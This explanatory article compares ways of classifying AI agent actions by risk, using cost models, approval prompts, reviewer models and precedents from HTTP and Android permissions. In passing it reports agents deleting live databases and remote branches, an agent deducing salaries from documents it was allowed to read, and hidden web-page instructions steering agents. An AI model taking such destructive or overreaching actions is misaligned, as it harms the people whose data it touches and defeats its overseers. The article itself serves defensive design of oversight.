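# Classifying AI agent actions by risk: two classes or graded levels

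## What is being classified when an agent's action is given a risk class?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by taking actions through software tools. Programmers use agents to edit code and run tests, and companies use them to answer customers, place trades or maintain databases. A wrong action can destroy or leak data, so developers set rules for which actions run at once, which wait for a person's consent, and which the system refuses. These rules require classifying actions by risk. Some systems use two classes, such as safe and destructive. Others rank actions on several levels, or record separate yes-or-no properties without ranking them. Comparing these designs is difficult without knowing what each one classifies and what its classes measure.

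### Agents, tool calls and approval prompts

The term "agent" has no agreed definition. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a usage study by the company that makes the programming agent Claude Code, acknowledges this and uses a working definition of an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or messaging other agents. Six national cyber security agencies list an agent's usual parts in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) as a large language model, external tools, data sources, memory and planning workflows.

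A tool is a function that the model can call. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected 177,436 tools from public repositories and divided them into perception tools that read data, reasoning tools that analyse it, and action tools that change something outside the agent. Measured by downloads, the share of use made up by action tools grew from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

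A tool call is one request by an agent to run a tool with given arguments, such as running "delete file" on notes.txt. The call's side effects are any changes it makes outside the agent and any data it sends out. Sent data is included because a web request can send a password to a stranger in its URL without changing any files.

An approval prompt lets a person allow or refuse a tool call before it runs. A typical one, shown in Anthropic's manual for Claude Code, contains a short description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command (`npm test`) and a notice that the command requires approval. The user can accept, accept and turn off further prompts for commands of that form, hand later decisions to an automatic mode, or refuse.

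A system could do without risk classes by asking a person to approve every call. In a submission to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Anthropic (2026) objects that this would remove much of the efficiency gain, and the person might as well do the task directly. People also pay less attention as they answer many prompts, which is called approval fatigue. Users accept 93% of prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Most calls may well deserve approval, so that figure alone does not prove carelessness. In the usage study, which sampled nearly a million tool calls, only 0.8% appeared irreversible.

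Letting agents run every action without asking has also caused damage. Stein points to agents whose mistakes deleted live databases, and Anthropic's internal incident log includes an agent that misread an instruction and deleted branches on a remote code server. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced in August 2026 that a reviewer model would replace the approval prompts on several plans. This model judges another agent's proposed actions, so it still has to separate the dangerous ones from the rest.

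### The tool, the call and the session

The simplest method is to give each tool a risk class. A designer labels the delete function destructive and the search function read-only, and the label applies to every later call. This works for narrow tools but badly for a shell, which runs any command typed into it, because one label has to cover both listing a folder and wiping a disk.

Classifying the call is more precise than classifying the tool. Claude Code treats the file-search command `find` as read-only and normally runs it without asking, but according to Anthropic's manual, it asks first if the command includes the option `-delete`. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (Younesi, 2026) assigns one of four risk tiers to each combination of tool and arguments, so the same tool can fall into different tiers. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) combines the two approaches. It fixes for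 each tool whether its effect is reversible, but uses the arguments to determine whether an email or invitation will reach an outsider.

Even the full text of a call may not show how risky it is. A command that deletes a database table may look the same whether it runs on a test copy, where it is routine, or on the live system, where it is a disaster. Anthropic lists among its main concerns agents mistaking a shared resource for a test one, or someone else's branch for their own. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium* records, from a workshop of about 140 experts, that a risk-based classification of tools will depend on the conditions of deployment.

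The third candidate is the whole session. A post on the blog of the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting tools to agents, argues that a tool for searching email "isn't safe or dangerous on its own". The tool becomes dangerous when the same session also contains untrusted text, such as a web page with hidden instructions, and a way to send data out. Anthropic gives an example with no attacker, in which an agent barred from the personnel system works out employees' salaries from budget documents, offer letters and public information, all of which it had permission to read. No single call in that session deserves a high risk class. The usage study's 0.8% figure also misses this kind of risk, because the researchers could only examine calls in isolation.

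### What the class measures

In ordinary usage, risk combines the severity of a harm with its likelihood. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for testing agents, illustrates severity by comparing a $500 transfer with a $500,000 one. Likelihood depends less on the action than on whether the agent has understood the request and whether someone has planted instructions in what it reads. Younesi treats the two separately. A small statistical model estimates the probability that a proposed call is wrong, and the system requires more confidence before it runs a call that changes or destroys something. Most risk labels describe only consequences, so a call can be labelled "destructive" even when the agent has picked the right target.

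An action is reversible if the earlier state can be restored. Owiredu-Ashley applies a technical test of whether the environment offers an operation that restores it. Creating a draft passes because the user can discard it, while deleting data from a store without version history fails. *AURA-Eval* adds a practical test of whether anyone can take back the consequences in the world. For example, the sender of an email can delete a copy but cannot make the recipient forget it.

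Scope of damage, which engineers often call the blast radius, is how far the harm can spread. The two works measure it differently. *AURA-Eval* counts how many people, files or services an action touches directly, and separately measures how much else depends on them, so a change to one settings file can score low on the first measure and high on the second. Owiredu-Ashley asks whether the effect extends beyond the user's own objects to another party or shared state.

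Severe actions aren't always irreversible, and irreversible actions aren't always severe. Deleting a large table is severe but reversible if a recent backup exists, while sending a trivial email harms nobody even though it can't be undone. The three kinds of scheme classify such actions differently.

A two-class scheme draws one distinction between actions and ignores every other difference. A graded scheme has three or more ordered levels. Owiredu-Ashley uses seven, while *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes twelve, running from actions without side effects to actions that expand the agent's own powers. An attribute scheme records several properties without ranking them. The Model Context Protocol has four self-declared tool properties: read-only, destructive, safe to repeat, and in contact with outside parties.

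Graded levels preserve information that two classes discard. In security tests of agents, as Owiredu-Ashley points out, "attack succeeded" covers both an agent that saved an attacker's note to a private file and an agent that gave an outsider standing access to a sensitive document. But an ordered scale requires ranking different kinds of harm against each other. On the seven-level scale, any effect on another party ranks above an irreversible loss to the user, so sending a calendar invitation to an attacker ranks above permanently deleting the user's own file. Some people would reverse that order. An attribute scheme avoids the ranking but leaves whoever writes the permission rule to combine the answers.

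### Five actions, sorted three ways

Five actions from programming work serve as running examples. The agent reads a file. It edits a file inside the project, where version control (software that stores every earlier state) keeps the old text. It installs a package, a bundle of code written by other people. It pushes to a shared branch, adding its changes to the copy of the code that colleagues work from. It deletes a table from a database that others use.

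| Action | Read or write | Safe or destructive | Low, medium or high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file | Read | Safe | Low |
| Edit a project file | Write | Safe | Low |
| Install a package | Write | Safe | Medium |
| Push to a shared branch | Write | Safe | Medium |
| Delete a shared database table | Write | Destructive | High |

"Destructive" here means removing something its owner cannot easily get back. The two-class schemes give the same result for the first and last actions but differ on editing, installing and pushing. These three all change something, so they count as writes, but they don't normally destroy anything. A system that prompts for every write would interrupt the user for all three, while one that prompts only for destruction would let them run.

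Combining the two cuts would produce a three-level scheme with the three disputed actions in the middle. The table instead puts the edit in the lowest level, because version control makes it easy to inspect and undo. Anthropic gives the same reason for letting Claude Code's automatic mode edit files inside the project without review. Installing a package stays in the middle even though it only adds files, because the code it adds may be hostile. The Australian Signals Directorate lists loading new packages as one way an agent can be exposed to untrusted code. A push also stays in the middle, because it affects other people. Deleting the database table is the least disputed entry. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, quotes the six agencies' advice that a human should approve actions "where the cost of error is high", with the deletion of critical records as one example.

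The other levels are debatable. Stein rates tools by how consequential decisions are in the occupations that use them, and so treats file editing as a medium-stakes task. The details of a call can also change an action's level. By default, Claude Code's automatic mode lets the agent install packages that the project already lists and push to its own working branch, but its reviewer model blocks direct pushes to the main branch. A force-push, which overwrites the branch's history, would be destructive by any of these definitions.

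### Classes and responses

The number of risk classes need not match the number of responses a system can give to a call (allow it, ask about it or block it). OpenHands' *Security & Action Confirmation*, the guide to an open toolkit for building programming agents, describes an analyser that labels each action low, medium, high or unknown. The action then either runs or needs the user's confirmation. A separate setting, the threshold, determines the level at which the response changes. At the recommended threshold of high, one of the five actions in the table triggers a prompt. If an administrator lowers the threshold to medium, three do, although no action has changed class.

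Other systems give each risk class its own response. Under guidance from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, low-risk actions run autonomously, medium-risk actions proceed while an operator is notified, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for explicit approval. The response to medium-risk actions need not involve a person. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends approval by several agents for moderate stakes and adds a human for high stakes.

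If a system's response depends only on the class, it can have fewer responses than classes but not more. Separating two levels that lead to the same response doesn't change when the user is interrupted, though the prompt may show which level applies. The number of levels that can affect a decision depends on how harmful interruptions and accidents are.

### False positives and false negatives

A classification scheme's false positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it flags or blocks, and its false negative rate is the share of dangerous actions that it lets through.

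In a hypothetical session, an agent makes 100 calls: 60 file reads, 25 edits, 10 package installs, 4 pushes and 1 table deletion. Two are dangerous. The deletion removes a table from the live database when the user meant the test copy, and one of the packages contains malicious code. The other 98 calls are harmless.

A system that prompts for every write flags 40 calls. It catches both dangerous calls, so its false negative rate is zero, but it also flags 38 of the 98 harmless ones, a false positive rate of 39%. Only 2 of its 40 warnings are correct, a positive predictive value of 5%. A system that prompts only for destructive actions flags only the deletion. Its false positive rate is zero, but its false negative rate is 50% because it misses the malicious package.

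With its threshold at medium, the graded scheme flags 15 calls: the installs, the pushes and the deletion. It catches both dangerous calls but also flags 13 of the 98 safe ones, a false positive rate of 13%. With the threshold at high, it flags only the deletion, and both error rates match those of the safe-or-destructive scheme.

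## How many risk levels can a decision use?

An error rate counts a needless prompt and a wrongly deleted database as one mistake each, although the prompt wastes a few seconds and the deletion may waste weeks of work. Scoring each outcome by how much harm it does lets a designer calculate the least harmful response to an action, and from that, how many classes of action the system has to tell apart.

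### Thresholds for asking and blocking

Suppose an agent proposes an action that is harmful with probability p and would then cause a loss H. A prompt costs c, mostly in the person's time, and the person catches a harmful action with probability d. Blocking an action that the user wanted costs B, because somebody then has to get the work done another way. Each response has an expected cost:

| Response | Expected cost |
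|---|---|
| Allow | pH |
| Ask | c + p(1 − d)H |
| Block | (1 − p)B |

Allowing the action has an expected loss of pH. Asking always incurs a loss of c, and the harm still occurs if the person misses it. Blocking prevents the harm but incurs a loss of B whenever the action would have been harmless.

Suppose an action has probability p of causing a loss H, a prompt costs c, and the person reviewing it catches a fraction d of harmful actions. Allowing the action has an expected cost of pH, while asking first has an expected cost of c + p(1 − d)H. Asking is therefore cheaper when the expected loss pH exceeds c/d. If a prompt costs $0.50 and the person catches every harmful action, the threshold is an expected loss of $0.50. If the person catches only one in ten, the threshold rises to $5. Fewer prompts are worthwhile when reviewers are inattentive, because each prompt prevents less harm.

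Asking has a lower expected loss than blocking when p is below (B − c) / (B + (1 − d)H). With a perfect reviewer, this threshold simplifies to 1 − c/B, so blocking makes sense only for actions that are almost certainly harmful. With an imperfect reviewer, the threshold falls as H grows, so a small chance of a very large loss can justify blocking.

For a given H and B, each response's cost is a straight line when plotted against p. The response with the lowest line has the lowest cost, and each line can be lowest over only one unbroken range of p. Three responses therefore divide the values of p into at most three ranges, separated by at most two thresholds. A fourth response would allow at most a fourth range.

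This reasoning is older than AI agents. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz applied it to LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted an appointment. Below one threshold it did nothing, above a higher one it opened the calendar, and in between it asked. Users could set both thresholds directly or enter the values of the outcomes and let the program calculate the thresholds. In medicine, Pauker and Kassirer had derived a similar pair of thresholds in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) for choosing whether to withhold treatment, order a test or treat immediately. The test corresponds to the approval prompt, because it imposes a burden and can give the wrong answer.

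For language models, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) proved in *Act or Escalate?* that a single threshold minimises expected cost when the only options are to act or to hand the decision to a person, who is assumed to get it right. If an error costs four times as much as a handover, the model should act only when it is at least 75% likely to be correct. They also proved that a constant bias in the model's estimate of its own accuracy raises the expected cost. A model left to decide when to ask applies a threshold that nobody chose. In their experiments on business decisions such as loan approvals and hotel bookings, GPT-5-mini switched from mostly handing over to mostly acting at about 53% accuracy, and the smaller GPT-5-nano did so at about 91%.

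Two equally likely errors can call for different responses because one may be easier to undo. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) compares opening the wrong file with emailing the wrong recipient, which is harder to undo. The cost model represents this difference in H.

The model assumes that people never refuse a harmless action. If they refused one in a hundred, and each refusal cost $50, the average prompt would cost about $0.50 more. The model also gives every prompt the same cost, although a long script takes more effort to check than a one-line command. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), a study of how often agents should question users, instead counts questions and adds surcharges based on how demanding and how justified each one is. Some losses are also hard to express in dollars. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), which sets out a similar framework, includes privacy as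 a cost and recommends either fixing the weights in advance or reporting the different kinds of cost separately.

### Pricing the five actions

The table prices the five running examples with c set at $0.50 and B at $50. These figures and the table's values of p and H are illustrative, not measured. The table shows the cost of asking a perfect reviewer and the cost of asking one who catches 13.6% of harmful actions, a rate found in one experiment.

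| Action | p | H | Allow | Ask, d = 1 | Ask, d = 0.136 | Block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file | 0.01% | $100 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $0.51 | $50.00 |
| Edit a project file | 1% | $10 | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.59 | $49.50 |
| Install a package | 0.1% | $1,000 | $1.00 | $0.50 | $1.36 | $49.95 |
| Push to a shared branch | 1% | $500 | $5.00 | $0.50 | $4.82 | $49.50 |
| Delete a shared database table | 2% | $100,000 | $2,000.00 | $0.50 | $1,728.50 | $49.00 |

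With a perfect reviewer, the cheapest policy allows the read and the edit and asks about the other three actions. Blocking is never the cheapest response, even for the deletion, because a prompt costs only fifty cents and the reviewer will stop the deletion if it is wrong. The policy therefore needs only two classes, actions to allow and actions to ask about.

With the weak reviewer, the expected loss needed to justify a prompt rises from $0.50 to about $3.68. The package install, with an expected loss of $1, now runs without a prompt. The push still justifies a prompt, but only barely. The system should block the deletion, because a prompt would leave an expected loss of more than $1,700. The cheapest policy now uses all three responses (run, ask and block), so the system needs three classes.

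Weak review makes the third class worthwhile because a prompt doesn't protect well enough against the worst actions. On these figures, blocking the deletion becomes better than asking about it once the reviewer's catch rate drops below about 97.6%. Below 10%, even the push isn't worth a prompt, so the best policy allows four actions and blocks one, which again takes only two classes.

The result for the deletion also depends on B. If blocking a wanted deletion cost more than about $1,760, perhaps because it held up an urgent repair, asking would be cheaper than blocking even with the weak reviewer.

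### When an extra level changes something

An extra risk level doesn't change which actions run unless it triggers a different response or different users want to set different thresholds.

*SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) argues for an extra level of the first kind. Many systems use a guard model, which labels each proposed action safe or unsafe. The paper objects that "unsafe" then covers both writing to a scratch file and erasing everyone's home folders. Its own guard model chooses whether to execute the action, ask the user or refuse. It asks when an action is acceptable in principle but the user's intention or the target is unclear, and refuses when the action would be unacceptable whatever the user intended.

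In the cost model, a system blocks the deletion because the reviewer would probably miss a mistake, whereas Chen and colleagues refuse an action when no answer from the user could make it acceptable. A deletion that the user may well want belongs in their "ask" class, however inattentive the user is. Two systems with the same three class names can therefore classify the same action differently. *Proactive Service Agents* similarly forbids an agent to act on outside systems when its permission is unclear, whatever the costs, though the agent may still ask.

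Users with different thresholds may need more than two levels between them, even if each user only allows an action or asks first. Suppose a prompt costs a hobbyist $0.50 and a consultant $2, and both catch every harmful action they review. On the figures above, the hobbyist should review package installs, while the consultant should let them run but still review pushes. A scheme that serves both has to separate installs from pushes, so it needs three levels. Each additional user adds at most one more threshold, so n such users need at most n + 1 levels.

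A decision can also use a numerical score. The guard model of Chen and colleagues gives a probability to each of its three responses, and a setting determines how strongly it must favour executing over asking before the action runs. A higher setting makes the system ask more often. With the same model, the setting that best balanced the two kinds of error was 0.78 for a password manager, 0.50 for a database service and 0.38 for a ticketing system. A single label of "safe" or "ask" fixed in advance would therefore have suited at most one of the three services.

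Ratings that feed into a later decision can also need more levels than the decision itself. In *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, Mungan shows this for medical tests with graded results. The best cutoff for calling a result positive depends on how likely the disease was before the test, and formulas that ignore this dependence recommend too little testing. By analogy, a moderately suspicious score from a reviewer model might justify blocking a deletion but not a file edit. If the reviewer model reports only "safe" or "unsafe", the system can't make that distinction.

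US terror alerts illustrate what happens when people don't know how to respond to a level. Until 2011 the government used a five-colour scale. A task force reviewed it in 2009, and the Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009) records its finding that the scale had worked reasonably well for emergency services, which used it to adjust their own response, but poorly for the public. The task force split evenly on whether to keep a graded scale. It recommended three levels instead of five if the government kept one, and advised that every public alert include steps for people to take. Sacramento County's *The National Terrorism Advisory System (NTAS)* describes the replacement, which has two kinds of alert, elevated and imminent.

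The colours had other problems besides their number. *DHS to Scrap Color Code Terror Alerts by April* (Thomas and Ryan, 2011) quotes the task force's complaint about a "lack of credibility and clarity", and task force members noted that the level tended to go up and not come down again. The episode is consistent with the idea that levels should match responses, but it can't show how much the extra levels contributed to the failure.

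### Levels for logs, audits and explanations

A level that doesn't change the response may still be useful afterwards. Suppose an administrator wants to know how many prompts a stricter threshold would cause. They can count them from a log that separates installs from edits, but not from one that records only "allowed". In the session of 100 calls described earlier, the best policy for a perfect reviewer produces 15 prompts, and the best policy for the weak reviewer produces 4 prompts and 1 block. An administrator could work out these counts from old records without classifying the calls again.

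Software security offers a precedent for recording such information without using it in the decision. To prioritize software flaws for fixing, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (2022), sorts them into four outcomes called Track, Track*, Attend and Act. Its analysts also record whether a fix is available and how difficult it is to apply. This information never changes the outcome, but the agency considers it vital for managing the flaw.

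Track and Track* are a borderline case in the same guide. CISA recommends fixing both kinds of flaw on the same standard schedule, but Track* flaws may need closer monitoring for changes. That monitoring counts as a separate response only if someone actually does it.

CISA's scheme follows Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization. CERT/CC's *Representing Information for Decisions About Vulnerabilities*, which explains the reasoning behind that method, argues that a risk assessment should produce a decision, not a score. The usual severity scores for software flaws run up to 10 and are designed to be accurate to within half a point. The line between "high" and "critical" is 9.0, so CERT/CC estimates that a flaw scoring 8.9 is 60% high and 40% critical. CERT/CC also wants results to be explainable, so that people can find errors and justify their decisions.

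An explanation needs more detail than a level provides. A user who sees "medium risk" can't tell whether a package came from an unknown publisher or a push would affect forty colleagues. If the log stores these facts, an auditor can also apply a new scale later. Auditors' needs are therefore a good reason to record the properties of each action, but a weaker reason to add levels to the permission rule. Showing the level in a prompt, however, might make people read more carefully. That would raise d, and a more prominent prompt would then count as a separate response.

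### The case for two classes

A two-class scheme is easier to state and check than a graded one. A user can remember a rule such as "The agent asks before every write", and a tester can try to break it. A five-level scheme has four boundaries. Designers need to define each one, testers need examples for it, and reviewers can disagree about it.

The middle class, asking, can be harder to assign than executing or refusing. Claude Opus 4.7, the most accurate general-purpose model that Chen and colleagues tested, scored 81% for executing, 73% for refusing and 62% for asking on a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms. A smaller model that they trained for the task reached 89% for asking, so the difficulty isn't inherent in having three classes. But a developer who adds a middle class may have to train or tune a model to assign it accurately.

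The benefit of the third class can also be small. If the agent performs each of the five actions once and the reviewer catches 13.6% of harmful ones, the best three-response policy has a total expected cost of $54.93. A system without prompts, which can only allow or block, would let the push run and block the deletion, for a total expected cost of $55.11, or 18 cents more.

A system that can only allow or ask does far worse, at $1,734.43, because it relies on the weak reviewer to stop the deletion. Both of these simpler systems have two classes, so on these figures being able to block matters much more than having a third level. The ranking would change with a better reviewer or a more expensive block, and with a perfect reviewer the ability to ask would matter instead.

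### Cox's criticism of risk matrices

Designers often build graded scales from a risk matrix, a table that combines ratings for likelihood and severity into a risk level. Such tables are common in engineering, project management and counter-terrorism. Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that these tables can give a smaller risk a higher level than a larger one.

Even a simple matrix can produce the error. Call a likelihood high if it is at least 10%, and a loss high if it is at least $1,000. An action is high risk if both ratings are high, medium if only one is, and low if neither is. A 9% chance of losing $100,000 is then a medium risk, with an expected loss of $9,000. An 11% chance of losing $1,100 is a high risk, though its expected loss is only $121.

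The error arises because the matrix divides likelihood and loss into ranges separately, while expected loss depends on their product. In this matrix, every low risk has an expected loss below $100 and every high risk has one of at least $100, so a high risk always has a greater expected loss than a low one. But a medium risk can have an expected loss of a few cents or of millions of dollars.

Removing the medium level would make matters worse. If the designer relabelled medium risks as low, the low class would include the $9,000 risk while the high class still included the $121 one. If the designer relabelled them as high, a 0.1% chance of losing $1,000, an expected loss of $1, would rank above a 9% chance of losing $900, an expected loss of $81. Cox proved more generally that any matrix that reliably separates its highest risks from its lowest needs at least three levels. Eight to Late's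 *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains this result for project managers. A system can still use just two classes, and so two responses, without any reversals if it multiplies p by H and makes a single cut.

The same matrix does badly on the five actions. All five have a likelihood below 10%, so only the loss affects their level. The matrix rates the push low and the install medium, although the push has five times the expected loss. It also rates the deletion medium, although the deletion's expected loss is 2,000 times the install's. Cox calls this "range compression". A system with the weak reviewer should allow the install, ask about the push and block the deletion. No assignment of responses to these levels can produce that policy, because the install and the deletion share a level.

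Cox also finds that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of risks. A matrix can do worse than choosing at random when severe events tend to be rare and mild ones common. An agent's most damaging actions may likewise be among its least frequent mistakes. Cox adds that different people can give the same risk opposite ratings, because terms such as "severe" require judgement.

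Published matrices often have these faults. An article in JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, reports that most of the oil industry papers in one review had inconsistently coloured matrices, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones. Numbering the levels doesn't fix the problem. Wolters Kluwer criticises British aviation guidance for multiplying these numbers, which makes one combination of ratings look exactly twice as risky as another. The numbers only rank the levels, so multiplying them can't show how much riskier one combination is.

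Defenders of risk matrices mostly reply that the matrices are for screening and discussion, not calculation. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* describes them as a quick way to show managers the most significant risks without overwhelming them with detail. Practitioners add that a matrix gets people in a meeting to discuss their assumptions, which may matter more than the rating. These replies are somewhat convincing when a security team is writing an agent's permission rules, but less so when software assigns the level and acts on it, because nobody discusses the rating before the action runs.

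Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, accept that conventional risk matrices have serious problems and try to fix them for weather warnings. They define each category with numbers, such as more than 100 mm of rain in a day, and make the severity categories overlap, so that "moderate or worse" includes severe and extreme events. If warnings start at a 10% chance and the categories are separate, a forecast with a 9% chance each of moderate, severe and extreme rain triggers no warning, while an 11% chance of moderate rain alone does. With overlapping categories, the first, more threatening forecast counts as a 27% chance of moderate rain or worse, so it triggers a warning too.

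Taggart and Wilke's design guarantees that a warning level never falls when the likelihood or severity of the hazard rises, but not that levels follow expected loss. A 9% chance of extreme rain, with no chance of anything milder, would produce no warning, while an 11% chance of moderate rain would produce one. They leave the choice of cuts to the warning service and its users, and recommend the method for other fields only where the matrix is an adequate model of the risk. A matrix that ignores every likelihood below 10% would not be an adequate model for an agent that can delete a database.

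## How did software classify side effects before AI agents?

Long before AI agents, web browsers, phones and desktop computers needed rules for what a program could do without asking. Their designers sorted actions by simple facts, such as whether a request changes anything, what data it reaches, or whether it needs an administrator's rights. They rarely estimated probabilities or losses. Security teams faced a related problem when deciding which software flaws to fix first, and they argued openly about whether a graded scale helps. None of the evidence in this section comes from AI agents, but it includes large-scale records of how such schemes worked in practice.

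### Safe and repeatable web requests

Browsers and other programs use the HTTP protocol to send requests to web servers. Each request names a method, such as GET to fetch a page or DELETE to remove one, and each method is classified by two yes-or-no properties. The current standard, *HTTP Semantics* (RFC 9110; Fielding, 2022), defines a method as safe if it is essentially read-only, meaning that the program sending the request neither asks for nor expects any change on the server. A method is idempotent if sending the same request several times is meant to have the same effect as sending it once.

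| Method | Purpose | Safe | Idempotent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GET | Fetch a page or file | Yes | Yes |
| PUT | Create or replace a page or file | No | Yes |
| DELETE | Remove a page or file | No | Yes |
| POST | Submit data for the server to process | No | No |

Programs can send safe requests without asking anyone. Search engines do this with crawlers, which visit pages by following links, and some browsers do it when they prefetch pages, loading them before the user clicks. Programs can also repeat an idempotent request if the connection fails before the reply arrives, when they can't tell whether the server acted. A program can repeat a PUT because storing the same file twice leaves the same file, but repeating a POST might place an order twice.

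HTTP classifies request methods by properties that don't rank harm. Deleting a page is idempotent because repeating the request has no further effect, while posting a comment usually isn't because a repeated request would post it twice. A permission rule that treated idempotent requests as milder would therefore restrict the deletion less than the comment. IANA's official *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP) Method Registry* (2014) has columns for whether a method is safe and whether it is idempotent, but none for severity.

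"Safe" describes only what the sender asks for, not everything that happens as a result. A server may log the request and fill up its disk, or charge an advertiser because someone followed an advertisement. Fielding counts both requests as safe because the sender didn't ask for those effects and isn't accountable for them.

The definition also doesn't cover information the request reveals, such as a password in its URL. Fielding notes that POST, an unsafe method, can keep private data out of the URL.

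### The Google Web Accelerator

In May 2005 Google released a test version of Web Accelerator, a program that sped up browsing partly by prefetching the pages behind links. Within two days, customers of the software company 37signals reported that their pages had disappeared from Backpack, its new online organiser. The company's blog post, Signal v. Noise's *Google Web Accelerator* (2005), explained the cause. Web applications often used ordinary links, which send GET requests, for commands such as "delete this", and the accelerator triggered these commands by following every link. Some sites had added a script that asked "Are you sure?" when a person clicked, but the accelerator fetched the address without running it.

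Google had tried to avoid this by making the accelerator skip any link with a question mark in its address, because developers usually put commands such as deletions after the question mark. Hicks (2005) reported in *Googles Accelerator Breaks Web Apps, Security* that Marissa Mayer, a Google director, acknowledged that this assumption might be wrong. 37signals blocked the accelerator within 30 minutes of finding the cause.

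The known damage was small. Only a few 37signals customers complained, and some developers who tested the accelerator on their own sites couldn't reproduce the problem. But the problem wasn't limited to 37signals. A web programmer told Hicks he could no longer use his online email, apparently because the accelerator kept following the sign-out link.

Developers disagreed about who was at fault. Many told 37signals that a GET request should never delete anything. Jason Fried, the company's president, admitted that a deletion should technically be a button instead of a link, but argued that Google had to deal with the web as it was. Willison (2005) pointed out in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs* that, under the standard of the time, GET "should not" do anything except retrieve, but that "should not" in internet standards allows exceptions for valid reasons.

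David Heinemeier Hansson of 37signals thought a login page was a valid reason to let ordinary links change data, because crawlers couldn't get past one. That was a reasonable assumption until Google Web Accelerator, which ran on the user's own computer, began following links on pages the user had logged in to see. An AI agent working in a signed-in browser has the same access.

Today's standard (Fielding) is stricter, requiring a site's owner to disable any unsafe action requested with a safe method, such as a deletion through an address ending in "page?do=delete". This makes the owner responsible, but a crawler or other program usually can't check in advance whether a server will behave as the method's class requires. The tool properties in the Model Context Protocol raise the same difficulty.

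The two properties remain in use. The IETF, which develops internet standards, has designed a new method called QUERY that is both safe and idempotent but can carry a long query in the request body. Developers had often used POST for complicated searches, which put harmless requests in the same class as purchases. According to http.dev's *HTTP Methods*, Google's crawlers now send some POST, PUT and DELETE requests because they run the scripts on the pages they visit. The method still identifies the type of request, but site operators can no longer assume that crawlers send only safe requests.

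### Android's permission levels

Android, Google's phone operating system, enforces its classes itself, whereas HTTP relies on each website to honour the class of a request. An Android app needs a permission for each protected resource, such as the camera or the contact list, and every permission has a protection level. The system grants normal permissions automatically and dangerous permissions only if the user agrees. It grants signature permissions only to apps signed with the same digital key as the software that defined the permission, which reserves many powerful functions for the phone's manufacturer.

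These levels correspond roughly to allowing, asking and refusing. A signature permission depends on who wrote the app, so the same request can succeed for the manufacturer's own software and fail for everyone else's. The levels therefore aren't a simple scale of harm.

Until 2015, Android listed an app's dangerous permissions when the user installed it, and the user could accept them all or cancel. Android's designers chose this to avoid frequent prompts, which they expected would teach people to press "OK" on any dialog. In 2011, Felt, Ha and colleagues tested whether people read the lists, using an online survey of 308 Android users and a laboratory study of 25 (*Android Permissions*).

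In the laboratory study, participants installed a coupon app on their own phones without knowing that the researchers were interested in security. Of the 24 whose attention the researchers could assess, 4 (17%) looked at the permissions, 10 knew about the permissions list but didn't look, and 10 didn't know it existed. Because the sample was so small, the true share who look could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 37%. But the survey, which had different weaknesses, found almost the same share, with 17.5% of respondents saying they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app.

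Few people understood the list either. Each survey respondent answered three questions about what particular permissions allow, and only 8 of 302 got all three right. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct option and no wrong ones, though about half of the answers contained at least one correct option. In the laboratory, participants looked at the permissions of an app they already used and judged whether it could send text messages without their knowledge. Only 9 of 25 were right, which was no better than guessing.

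Some of the confusion arose because Android grouped permissions under large category headings, and people tended to read the heading instead of the details. The permission to make phone calls appeared under "Services that cost you money". When asked about it, 35% of people correctly answered that the app could place calls, but 32% thought the app could charge their credit card. Felt and colleagues still favoured keeping categories, because they shorten the list, but wanted more accurate names.

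The permission lists did help some people. Five of the 25 laboratory participants could describe a time they had rejected an app because of its permissions, although two of the five understood permissions very poorly. Felt and colleagues suggested that a knowledgeable minority might protect everyone else by writing critical reviews. An agent's approval prompt rarely offers that protection, because usually only one person sees it before the action runs.

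About 90% of apps asked for at least one permission that triggered a warning, and three participants volunteered that they had stopped reading the permission lists. Felt and colleagues therefore recommended hiding permissions with no clear risk, such as connecting to a Bluetooth device, and describing possible harm instead of technical resources. They advised against letting users grant permissions one by one until people understood permissions better.

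### Asking at the moment of use

Android 6.0, released in 2015, let users decide on each dangerous permission separately. An app requests the permission when it first needs it, and the user can refuse and still keep the app. Google also reclassified full internet access, one of the most common permissions, from dangerous to normal. This removed a warning from most apps, but it also let apps send data out without the user's agreement.

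Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015), in *Android Permissions Remystified*, measured how many prompts such a system would need. They gave 36 people phones with a modified version of Android, which recorded each time an app used a permission during an ordinary week. The phones logged 27 million uses, or more than 100,000 per person per day. About 75% came from apps that the user couldn't see running, often because the screen was off.

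Most of these requests were trivial, such as checking for an internet connection. The researchers focused on 12 permissions that earlier work had recommended for prompts, such as those for location, text messages and browsing history. Even within this group, apps obtained sensitive data about 5,100 times per person per day, or 213 times an hour. Classifying these permissions as dangerous and asking users every time would have made the phones unusable.

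Asking only on first use would have produced far fewer prompts. The researchers counted one prompt for each combination of app, permission and visibility (whether the user could tell that the app was running), for a total of 34 per person during the week. The total would have been 29 if the phone asked only when an app was about to obtain sensitive data, and 21 of those 29 concerned location. Requests made while the phone was idle would have added about 7 more.

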